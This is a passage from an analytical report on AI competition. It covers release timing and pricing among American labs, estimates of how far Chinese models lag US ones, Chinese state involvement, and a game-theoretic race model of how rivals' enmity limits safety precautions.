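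OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days after the memo. It could not have trained a frontier model in that time, and SiliconANGLE reports that a new flagship reasoning model was already in development. The code red may have changed the launch date or how many people worked on the final version.

Outsiders know about this memo only because somebody leaked it. A dramatic announcement to thousands of employees is much more likely to leak than a routine meeting in which three executives move a launch by a week. The documented cases are therefore a poor sample of how companies usually set their schedules.

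### Launches days apart

Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other on 5 February 2026, according to the Oxford e-Research Centre (2026). In September they released Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra two days apart. Google and Meta also released models in the same 72 hours, according to The CODEW's *AI Watch* (2026), which makes it hard to tell which company was reacting to which.

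Some of this clustering would happen even if the companies ignored one another. Epoch AI's table lists 23 launch dates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI between January and July 2026, counting models a company released on the same day as one launch. All but two fell on a Tuesday, Wednesday or Thursday. Twelve of the 23 were within two days of a launch by another of the five companies. We would expect about ten if each company had picked its weeks at random and always launched midweek. On the same assumptions, OpenAI and Anthropic would have had a more than one-in-three chance of launching on the same day at least once in those seven months.

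The companies' schedules can also line up without any of them reacting to a rival. Nvidia sells each new generation of chips to most of them at around the same time, so several can train larger models in the same period. They also adopt each other's methods. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, and within months Google and DeepSeek had models that worked similarly. Adopting a rival's method is loosely a response to that rival, but it would produce clustered releases even if no company had hurried.

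Forlini's *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as Anthropic's "answer" to GPT-6 Astra, which had come out 67 days earlier. The word is the reporter's own. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) likewise says OpenAI "answered" with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. But according to ifanr's *一夜之间，GPT-6.2 Astra 和 Fable 5.5 双双曝光，AI 圈疯狂 11 月要来了* (2026), news of GPT-6.2 Astra had leaked by 2 November, a week before Anthropic released the model it was supposedly answering.

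OpenAI clearly had Claude in mind when it announced GPT-6.2 Astra. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports OpenAI's claim that Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. The comparison was uneven, because Astra's score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113.

Google released Gemini 4 Argon in October and three more Gemini 4 models in November. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, described Google as continuing to accelerate its releases. The last of the three, Neon, came out one day after GPT-6.2. Alibaba had released Qwen4-Max one day before GPT-6.2, so if a short gap proved a reaction, OpenAI would have been reacting to Alibaba rather than Anthropic. TecAdmin doesn't suggest this, probably because few people in the industry expect OpenAI to time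 its releases around a Chinese launch. They may be right, but we can't tell from the release dates alone.

### Who holds the record

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows turnover at the top over a longer period. It combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one number for each model. A simple average would be misleading because few models have been tested on every benchmark and some benchmarks are much harder than others.

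Epoch AI instead estimates a capability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark, choosing the values that together best fit all the known scores. The predicted score is σ(α(C − D)), where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and α sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Some of the benchmark scores come from developers, who may choose flattering ones, so Epoch adds results from its own tests and independent leaderboards.

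OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model for 352 days from March 2023. Epoch AI counts 17 leading models between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus took the lead, and June 2026. They led for a median of about seven weeks, and none lasted 100 days.

Epoch AI lists 17 record-holding models. A different company took the lead nine times, or about once every three months, and OpenAI beat its own previous model the other eight times. Twelve of the models were OpenAI's, three were Anthropic's and two were Google's. The website Globaia, using later data, counts 12 changes between companies. Epoch classes every record holder since 2023 as American, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind, although another of its tables lists Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, under the United Kingdom.

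Four cases are too few to tell whether OpenAI hurries when it loses the lead. It took back the record after 40 and 84 days when Anthropic held it in 2024, and within about three weeks both times Google took it in 2025. When OpenAI was replacing its own record holder, it usually took about eight weeks. Retaking the lead faster than that could be a reaction to rivals, but it would also happen if OpenAI ignored them and released a better model every eight weeks. A rival that took the lead at a random point in those eight weeks would lose it after about four weeks on average.

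The record holder is also an imperfect guide to which rival a company worries about. No Claude model held the record between September 2024 and June 2026, yet Menlo Ventures estimates that by 2026 businesses were spending more on Anthropic's models than on OpenAI's. R1 never held the record either. It scored about three points below OpenAI's o1, released a month earlier, but still alarmed investors because it was cheap and anyone could download it.

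Small differences can decide which model ranks first in Epoch's index. In June 2026, one Epoch table put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro ahead of Claude Fable 5 by 0.29 points, while another put Fable ahead by 0.77. Both differences are well within the margin of error. Epoch also re-estimates every model's score as new results come in, so the companies did not have today's version of the index when they chose their launch dates.

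### Prices

Prices show a reaction more clearly than launches do, because a company can change them quickly. According to Forlini, The Information reported in late October 2026 that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was gaining on Claude Code because it cost less. On 9 November Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens (the units of text that customers pay for) and $40 per million output tokens. The previous version had cost $10 and $50, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Eight days after Anthropic's launch, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 and $40.

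The day before that launch, Alibaba had priced Qwen4-Max at $1.50 for input and $4.50 for output, according to TecAdmin. The new Astra costs more than five times as much for input and about nine times as much for output. OpenAI's cheaper model, Sol, is closer to Qwen4-Max's price, at $2 and $10. OpenAI cut the price of Astra, which competes with Claude Fable, but IBTimes UK reports that Sol's price stayed the same. If OpenAI had been worried mainly about Chinese prices, it would have made more sense to cut Sol's. OpenAI had no time to respond to Qwen4-Max itself, but other cheap Chinese models were already available.

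Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen costs $1.50 for input and $7.50 for output, and its input price is the same as Qwen4-Max's. Google launched it four days before Alibaba's model, so it wasn't matching that price. Chinese competition may still have pushed the cheaper American models towards this level over the previous two years, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the falling cost of running a model, or of competition among American developers, who would be undercutting one another anyway.

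Token prices also don't reflect how many tokens a model uses. A model with a higher token price can cost less per task if it gives shorter answers, and OpenAI advertised GPT-6.2 partly this way. A company can therefore respond to a cheap rival without changing its token prices.

### Open-weight models and hiring

Chinese pressure is easiest to see in open-weight models. Before 2025, OpenAI's last open-weight language model was GPT-2, released in 2019. Eleven days after DeepSeek's R1 came out, Altman wrote in a Reddit question-and-answer session that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Altman told CNBC later that month that one factor in the decision, though not the only one, was that the world would otherwise have built mostly on Chinese open models.

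OpenAI's release of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b is the strongest case of a foreign rival changing what an American frontier developer did. OpenAI reversed a policy of several years, and its chief executive gave Chinese competition as part of the reason. He also had a political reason to mention China, since the Trump administration had just called for more American open-weight models in its AI Action Plan. The release gave away little of OpenAI's lead. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scored about nine points below GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later and kept closed. In 2026 the best open-weight models were still about four months behind closed ones on average, according to Epoch.

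Meta had more to lose from R1 than companies that sell access to closed models did, because it was then giving away its Llama models and risked losing their place as the default choice for people who want to run a model themselves. The Information reported in January 2025 that Meta had set up several teams to work out how DeepSeek had built such a capable model so cheaply.

American developers seem to compete for researchers almost entirely with one another. Days after Meta recruited several OpenAI researchers in June 2025, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff in a memo that Wired later published that he felt as if someone had broken into their home and stolen something. He also said that OpenAI was reviewing pay. Chinese developers hardly figure in this competition, perhaps because researchers can move from OpenAI to Meta without leaving the San Francisco area, whereas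 joining DeepSeek would mean moving to China.

### Shortened safety tests

There is some evidence that OpenAI cut testing short to launch before a rival. In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that safety staff had been under pressure to finish their checks on GPT-4o in nine days, because executives wanted to launch it before Google's developer conference. OpenAI launched the model on 13 May, one day before the conference began. This is the only case in the table that links a specific limit on testing to the date of a specific rival's event. Google had announced the conference months in advance, so OpenAI could plan around it without waiting to see what Google released.

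In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside groups had to test new models from months to days, according to people familiar with the testing. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release, and one said that some of its dangerous capabilities came to light only after two months. Some o3 testers had less than a week. The sources blamed competitive pressure, and the newspaper named Meta, Google and xAI as the companies OpenAI was racing.

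OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That could be true, and shorter testing need not be worse, since an automated test can do in an hour what once took a person a week. But a fixed set of automated tests is likely to miss the kind of problem that people find only after two months of trying things out.

OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, within days of the report, and took back the record on Epoch's index from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. METR, which measures what frontier models can do, wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time and that more work might have revealed further capabilities. By late 2026 companies were also announcing delays for safety reasons. Anthropic, for example, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

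Both newspaper reports rely largely on unnamed staff, who may have known how long they had for testing but not why executives chose the date. Their accounts are better evidence of the shortened tests than of the motive. Still, the rivals in both reports are American, even though the Financial Times published its account less than three months after R1, when a Chinese competitor would have been the obvious one to blame.

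## How close are Chinese developers, and are they state projects?

In 2026 most tests put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Chinese developers are mostly commercial businesses, but the government funds some of them, influences which chips they use and could direct them more closely. An American developer's nearest rival is still usually another American company.

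### Measuring the gap

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading closed models by an average of four months, or eight points on its capabilities index, between 1 January and 28 May 2026. This is a fair proxy for the gap between China and the United States, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. To measure the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the last date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better.

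Epoch's estimate of the lag depends heavily on how it defines "significantly better". Epoch re-estimates every model's score many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of those re-estimates, which is a generous threshold. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6, and Gemini 3 Pro, which Google had released five months earlier, scored 153.5. Their margins of error overlap, so Epoch's rule may count Kimi K2.6 as having caught up. If Epoch had instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag would have been six months.

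The US Commerce Department's estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro lags by eight months comes from its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested the model in April on nine benchmarks in five fields. CAISI found it about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months. The two estimates differ mostly because they rely on different tests. V4 Pro scored 90% on a public set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap was wider on CAISI's own private programming test, where V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model properly.

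In June Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, released GLM-5.2. CAISI (2026) judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, then six months old, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a task it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, and V4 Pro did worse than a mid-range Claude model seven months older. AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has fewer of them. Through most of 2025, it had measured a lag of six to ten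 months, so the Chinese developers had gained ground.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 that same month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that the model reached step 17 of 32 on average in the simulated attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test with 41 real software flaws, the best American models gained full control of the target about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did. The assessment does not convert these results into a lag in months.

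More recent figures suggest that the gap stopped shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model in October, six to seven months behind in hacking ability. In late November, a journalist projected in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the overall lag could grow to nine months, because Chinese developers were losing access to rented chips and to the outputs of American models. Nobody has yet measured a nine-month gap.

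| Source | Date (2026) | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May | Best open-weight and best closed models, general ability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, general ability | About 8 months |
| AISI | July | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking only | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
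| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2, hacking only | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | October | GLM-5.3, hacking only | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

AISI and Epoch measure the lag differently. Suppose an American company releases model A on 1 January and a clearly better model B on 1 March, and a Chinese company releases a model that matches A on 1 May and nothing more until July. AISI would report a four-month lag, counting from A's release to the release of the Chinese model that matched it. Epoch counts from B's release, so its lag would grow from two months on 1 May to four by the end of June, averaging three.

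The choice of tests matters more. Developers can tune a model for public benchmarks, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often keep their questions secret by using an outside company's copy of a Chinese model, which may work less well than the original. This probably doesn't explain the eight-month gap CAISI found, since CAISI ran V4 Pro itself on rented Nvidia chips.

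Rankings can also change within weeks. Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in the world in July, but by mid-September it had dropped to ninth as American companies released new models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). The gap therefore looks small when measured just after a strong Chinese release.

Some of the most alarming figures compare benchmark scores rather than estimating the gap in months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis in which DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. A 3% difference could represent a few weeks of progress or most of a year, depending on how hard the last few points are to gain. Around the end of November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index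 and the best American one scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware. That index had recently changed its methods in a way that hurt Chinese models slightly.

The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says CAISI may have a political agenda, and points out that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap where Artificial Analysis's showed a steady one. The suspicion is reasonable, since CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. But CAISI's tests do not look rigged, because CAISI and AISI agree on how good GLM-5.2 is at hacking, and CAISI's estimate of a six-month lag in the model's general ability matches Epoch's stricter figure.

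These figures all measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Chinese developers will need the same amount of time to reach the current American level only if they advance as fast as American developers did. They might be slower because they have fewer chips, or faster because they can copy methods and train on American models' answers. AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

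### Models the companies have not released

The gap between public releases can understate a company's lead. The real gap between two companies' best systems is the gap between their releases, plus the time the leader holds back a finished model, minus the time the follower does. For example, if an American developer holds back a model for three months and a Chinese developer releases its own after one month, a six-month gap between releases means a real gap of eight months.

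American companies probably hold models back for longer than Chinese companies do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and CAISI compared V4 Pro only with publicly released models. Epoch AI warns that leading closed developers do not always release their best models, so its estimate of the gap may be too low.

Chinese developers also sometimes restrict access to their models. In August, Zhipu gave only selected security partners access to GLM-5.3, in controlled settings, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A secret government laboratory could in theory be ahead of all of them, but it would need many advanced chips and experienced researchers, and the Chinese companies are already short of chips.

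### What state backing consists of

A government can back a developer with money, orders, chips or contracts, and it can control where the developer's staff and technology go. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu differ on each of these.

Of the four, Zhipu has the clearest record of public funding. In March 2025 investment companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put about 1.8 billion yuan ($250 million) into it. It also has private shareholders, including Alibaba and Tencent. DeepSeek developed R1 with money from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that its founder Liang Wenfeng also started. Moonshot's best-known backer is Alibaba, which disclosed in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company. Alibaba itself is listed in New York and Hong Kong and pays for AI out of its other businesses. In February 2025 it said it would spend 380 billion yuan on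 cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, about 200 times what the three cities put into Zhipu.

All four companies need the government's permission to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public. Rules from 2023 require a security assessment and registration first, largely to control political content. The rules let officials block a product but don't specify what companies should build. In the best-known case of officials steering research, they encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's, the Financial Times reported in August 2025. The training runs kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training, and the model was late. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the government more recently pressed several leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips before release. A fund connected to the internet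 regulator also took a 1% stake in one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries in 2023. Such "golden shares" usually come with a say in decisions, but that subsidiary does not make the Qwen models.

Beijing's recent chip policy has restricted Chinese developers as well as helping them. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, Beijing limited imports to protect Chinese chipmakers. In 2025 the internet regulator had already told ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and Alibaba, which designs some of its own chips, to stop buying another Nvidia chip, according to the Financial Times. The newspaper also reported that local governments were cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips. Moonshot's staff said in an online question-and-answer session in late 2025 that they trained on Nvidia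 H800s and had fewer chips than American companies. A government in a hurry to reach powerful AI would probably let its best developers buy the best chips available, but Beijing has given priority to its chip industry, which has somewhat disadvantaged the developers.

Chinese public bodies also buy from these companies. A senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in procurement records for China's military and defence industry. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so the military could use them without the company's help, but the official claimed that DeepSeek was helping willingly. The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its trade blacklist in January 2025, saying the company had aided China's military modernisation, which Zhipu disputes. Alibaba has long sold cloud services to Chinese cities. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported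 that the White House had claimed in a memo that Alibaba helped the Chinese military target the United States. Alibaba denied this. Much less is known about Moonshot's government customers.

Government contracts alone are weak evidence that a developer is a state project. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and few people would call those companies state projects.

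Chinese companies differ most from American ones in how much control the state has over their people and technology. The Information reported in March 2025 that some DeepSeek employees could not travel abroad freely, and the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. After Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company that had moved to Singapore, China's commerce ministry announced in January 2026 that it would check whether the deal broke the country's technology export rules. The government could use the same powers on the founders of Moonshot or Zhipu.

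Zhipu is partly state-funded, and the Chinese government has at least tried to steer DeepSeek. Moonshot and Alibaba look more like ordinary companies, though the government can interfere with any company in the country. There is no public evidence that the government has told any of the four to build artificial general intelligence, or pooled their chips and staff for that purpose.

### What Beijing has asked for

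China's national plans focus mostly on spreading AI through the economy. The State Council launched the AI+ Initiative in August 2025 to put AI into science, industry, consumer goods, public services and government. The council aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The document never mentions artificial general intelligence. A government can meet targets like these with models months behind the frontier if they are cheap and reliable. According to Brookings, policymakers have also made "embodied AI", such as robots and self-driving cars, a target industry in the latest five-year plan.

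That plan, the 15th, covers 2026 to 2030 and does mention exploring paths to general AI. The Chinese phrase, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI of the kind chatbots already provide. The Communist Party's Politburo had already called for attention to general AI in April 2023. Beijing has some interest in the subject, but one phrase in a long plan is weak evidence of a crash programme, especially beside the numerical targets for adoption.

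Some Chinese executives have much more ambitious goals for AI than those in the government's documents. Brookings names Liang and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions in an industry that otherwise talks little about AGI. Liang has described AGI as DeepSeek's goal since 2023. In September 2025 Wu told Alibaba's annual cloud conference that AGI was certain to arrive and that the final goal was superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Wu also had a commercial interest in saying this, because customers who believe him will want a lot of the cloud computing Alibaba sells.

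People worried about China can argue that current plans matter less than what Beijing could do later. The companies already want to build AGI and have the researchers. The government has money, influence over who gets which chips, and the power to stop people from leaving. Graylin, who has spent 35 years building technology businesses in China and thinks Washington exaggerates the race, accepts that the Chinese state can direct these companies when it believes critical national interests are at stake. The state has moved quickly against technology companies before. In November 2020, regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start.

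That example shows how fast Beijing can stop a company, which is easier than making several companies build something together. DeepSeek and Alibaba use different software and mixes of chips, and their researchers have spent years trying to beat one another. In the one well-documented attempt to steer a leading developer, Beijing tried to move it to Huawei's chips, which delayed its model. A state-directed effort would probably begin with months of reorganisation. Outsiders might notice some of this through chip orders, or because well-known researchers disappeared from public work.

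The possibility of a Chinese state project is a good reason to watch for signs of one, but a weaker reason to act as if it had begun. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. When she asked people in Washington how large a lead over China would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. A developer that treats a possible future project as the rival it must stay ahead of has the same problem, because no measured lead could reassure it.

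### Whom Chinese developers compete with

Chinese developers compare their models with American ones but compete mainly with one another for customers, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell in mainland China. A company in Shanghai choosing a model therefore compares DeepSeek with Qwen or Kimi, not with Claude.

Liang described both kinds of rivalry in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr. His main complaint about the United States was the ban on advanced chips, which he called a bigger problem for DeepSeek than money. He said that people often described China as a year or two behind, but that the real gap was between inventing and imitating, and China could not remain a follower forever. He also argued, with OpenAI in mind, that closed models could not keep others from catching up.

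When Liang talked about prices, the rivals he discussed were Chinese. DeepSeek released its V2 model in May 2024 at one yuan per million input tokens. Zhipu cut the price of a basic model, and ByteDance then lowered the price of its main model to about DeepSeek's level. Within days, Alibaba cut one price by 97%, and Baidu, the search company, made two of its models free. This sequence took about two weeks, and no American price cut set it off. Liang said that DeepSeek had not meant to start a price war and had charged a little more than its costs.

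The price war has continued. Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence counts more than 1,100 language models on the Chinese market and thinks the industry may not make a profit until 2030, according to Mint. Before the Lunar New Year in February 2026, Alibaba set aside three billion yuan for promotions to attract users to its Qwen app, three times what Tencent had promised for its own chatbot. The money was for gaining market share at home, not for research, and a company preoccupied with beating OpenAI to AGI would have had a better use for it.

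Chinese developers overtake one another at least as often as American ones do. In CAISI's evaluations, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model in November 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro replaced it in April 2026, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in June. Kimi K3 then beat GLM-5.2 on hacking tests in July. The lead thus changed companies three times in about eight months, although CAISI did not test every Chinese model and the last comparison covered only hacking. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese developers that take turns at the top.

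A domestic competitor can also affect when a Chinese company releases a model. On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Alibaba announced Qwen2.5-Max and claimed that it beat DeepSeek's V3. That was the first day of the Lunar New Year, when most of China is on holiday. Alibaba must have trained the model before R1 appeared, but it probably chose that date because DeepSeek was in the news. Moonshot released a reasoning model on the same day as R1, but this is weaker evidence because Chinese companies often launch products just before the holiday.

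The first Chinese model developers to list on a stock market were Zhipu, in Hong Kong on 8 January 2026, and MiniMax, which makes chatbots and video generators, a day later. In its prospectus, Zhipu compared itself with other Chinese companies, reporting that it ranked second among the country's developers of general-purpose models by 2024 revenue, with 6.6% of the market. Graylin says that over 60% of Zhipu's revenue comes from installing models on business customers' own machines, a market in which its competitors are mostly local. MiniMax, by contrast, reported that more than 70% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China, so its customers can easily choose an American product instead.

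The leaders of Qwen and Zhipu name American companies when they discuss research. At a conference in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Qwen, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI and Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He said that OpenAI could devote huge amounts of computing power to the next generation of models, while Alibaba used most of its own just to serve customers. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, told the same audience that the gap with the United States might be widening. He probably meant it, since Zhipu had listed on the stock market two days earlier and its new shareholders would have preferred to hear the opposite.

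## How does the identity of a rival affect safety choices?

A developer feels more pressure to cut back on safety when a rival is closer behind and willing to take bigger risks to avoid losing. If only closeness mattered, American developers should worry mostly about each other, since they are usually closer to one another than to Chinese developers. But in the best-known mathematical model of an AI race, a distant rival can matter more than a close one if the distant rival minds losing much more than the close one does.

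### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Once a team has won, the other teams' precautions don't affect the probability of disaster.

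A team values winning with a safe system at 1, a rival doing so at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. The letter e stands for enmity, which is how much worse the team finds a rival's success than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can win only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. Losing is worth s(1 − e), which is the chance that the leader's AI works times the value of a rival's success. The follower will cut its precautions and overtake if

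s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore sustain safety of at most Δ/e (its lead divided by the follower's enmity), or 1 if that fraction is greater than 1. If it tries to be safer, the follower undercuts it, the leader cuts its own precautions in response, and this repeats until the leader is back at Δ/e. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.2, the limit is 0.5. The follower could still win by dropping its safety just below 0.4, but it has no reason to, because winning would then be worth slightly less than 0.4 to it, while losing is worth 0.4 (0.5 × 0.8).

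In this formula, the limit depends on the follower's enmity, not on how the leader feels about losing. This is easy to miss because Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity. An American leader has to cut its precautions because of how badly a Chinese follower wants to stop it winning. Speeches by American executives about the dangers of a Chinese lead provide very little evidence of the follower's enmity.

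Because the leading team's advantage can vary, Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and some maximum. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, their formula gives a 42% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity lowers the chance to 23%. Increasing the number of teams to five instead raises it to 67%.

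### A near rival and a hostile one

Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that enmity could differ between teams, but they don't work out what happens if it does. The extension below is not theirs, though it follows from the same reasoning. Each follower has its own gap and its own enmity, and each will overtake if the leader's safety exceeds its gap divided by its enmity. The leader has to stay within all of these limits at once, so the lowest one decides:

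s = the smallest of 1, Δ₁/e₁, Δ₂/e₂, and so on.

At that level, no follower gains by undercutting the leader. If the leader were any safer, the follower with the lowest limit would be tempted to undercut it, so that follower is the binding rival.

A domestic follower that is 0.1 behind the leader with an enmity of 0.2 allows the leader a safety of 0.5, while a foreign follower that is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 1 allows only 0.3. If the leader faces both, the foreign rival sets the limit on safety, even though it is three times as far behind. The table shows what happens when the foreign gap doubles, when the domestic follower is as hostile as the foreign one, and when the domestic firms agree not to overtake each other.

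| Case | Domestic limit | Foreign limit | Leader's highest safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic enmity 0.2, foreign enmity 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Same, foreign gap doubled | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Same, domestic firms coordinate instead | None | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Both enmities 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Same, foreign gap doubled | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Same, domestic firms coordinate instead | None | 0.3 | 0.3 |
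| Same, domestic firms coordinate and foreign gap doubled | None | 0.6 | 0.6 |

In the first case, doubling the foreign gap helps only until the domestic rival becomes the binding constraint at 0.5. Delaying the foreign developer further has no effect. If both followers have an enmity of 1, slowing the foreign one achieves nothing unless the domestic firms coordinate. Similarly, domestic coordination achieves nothing while the foreign rival is the binding constraint.

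These numbers have no natural unit, and nobody knows how many months of lead equal 0.1. But the comparison between two rivals depends only on ratios. The foreign rival is binding if the ratio of its enmity to the domestic rival's is greater than the same ratio for distance. If the domestic rival is two months behind and the foreign rival is eight, the foreign rival must be more than four times as hostile to be binding, assuming each month of lead represents the same amount of capability. Enmity can't exceed 1 in this model, so the domestic rival's would have to be below 0.25.

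An enmity of 1 is also an extreme assumption. Suppose the leader in the example raised its safety from 0.3 to 0.35. The foreign follower would then cut its own safety to just below 0.05 to win, accepting a 95% chance of a disaster that would hurt it too. It is hard to imagine Moonshot or Alibaba making that choice for commercial reasons, but a government that expected an American victory to end its rule might be more willing. It therefore matters whether Chinese developers are state projects, because a state could bring its own enmity to the race.

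Companies can also have high enmity without any political hostility. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same model to firms, where losing means a competitor takes the profits. A windfall clause, a promise to share extraordinary profits, should reduce enmity because the losers would get something. Google, as a shareholder in Anthropic, would already gain something if Anthropic won. A company that expected to go bankrupt if it came second would have much higher enmity, perhaps far above 0.2.

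Policies can also change enmity. Suppose a foreign follower is 0.3 behind with an enmity of 0.6, which limits the leader's safety to 0.5. If export controls widened the gap to 0.36 but also raised the follower's enmity to 0.8, the limit would fall to 0.45. In this model, controls on the foreign rival that sets the limit lower it if they raise that rival's enmity proportionally more than they widen the gap.

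### When firms can cooperate

Domestic coordination makes a large difference in some rows of the table, so its likelihood matters. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) treated safety as a collective action problem, in which every company would prefer a more careful industry but none wants to be careful alone. All three worked at OpenAI at the time.

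They list five conditions that make cooperation more likely:

- Companies trust one another to cooperate (high trust).
- They all gain a lot if everyone cooperates (shared upside).
- A company that cooperates while others don't loses little (low exposure).
- A company that cheats while others cooperate gains little (low advantage).
- They all lose a lot if nobody cooperates (shared downside).

Exposure is less of a problem between domestic rivals, because one law can bind them all. Trust is probably easier too, because staff move between the companies and one court system can enforce their contracts. But advantage may be a bigger problem at home, because customers can switch from Claude to ChatGPT in an afternoon, so a firm that cheats on an agreement could quickly gain a lot of business. If the disaster would be global, the shared downside is the same for domestic and foreign rivals.

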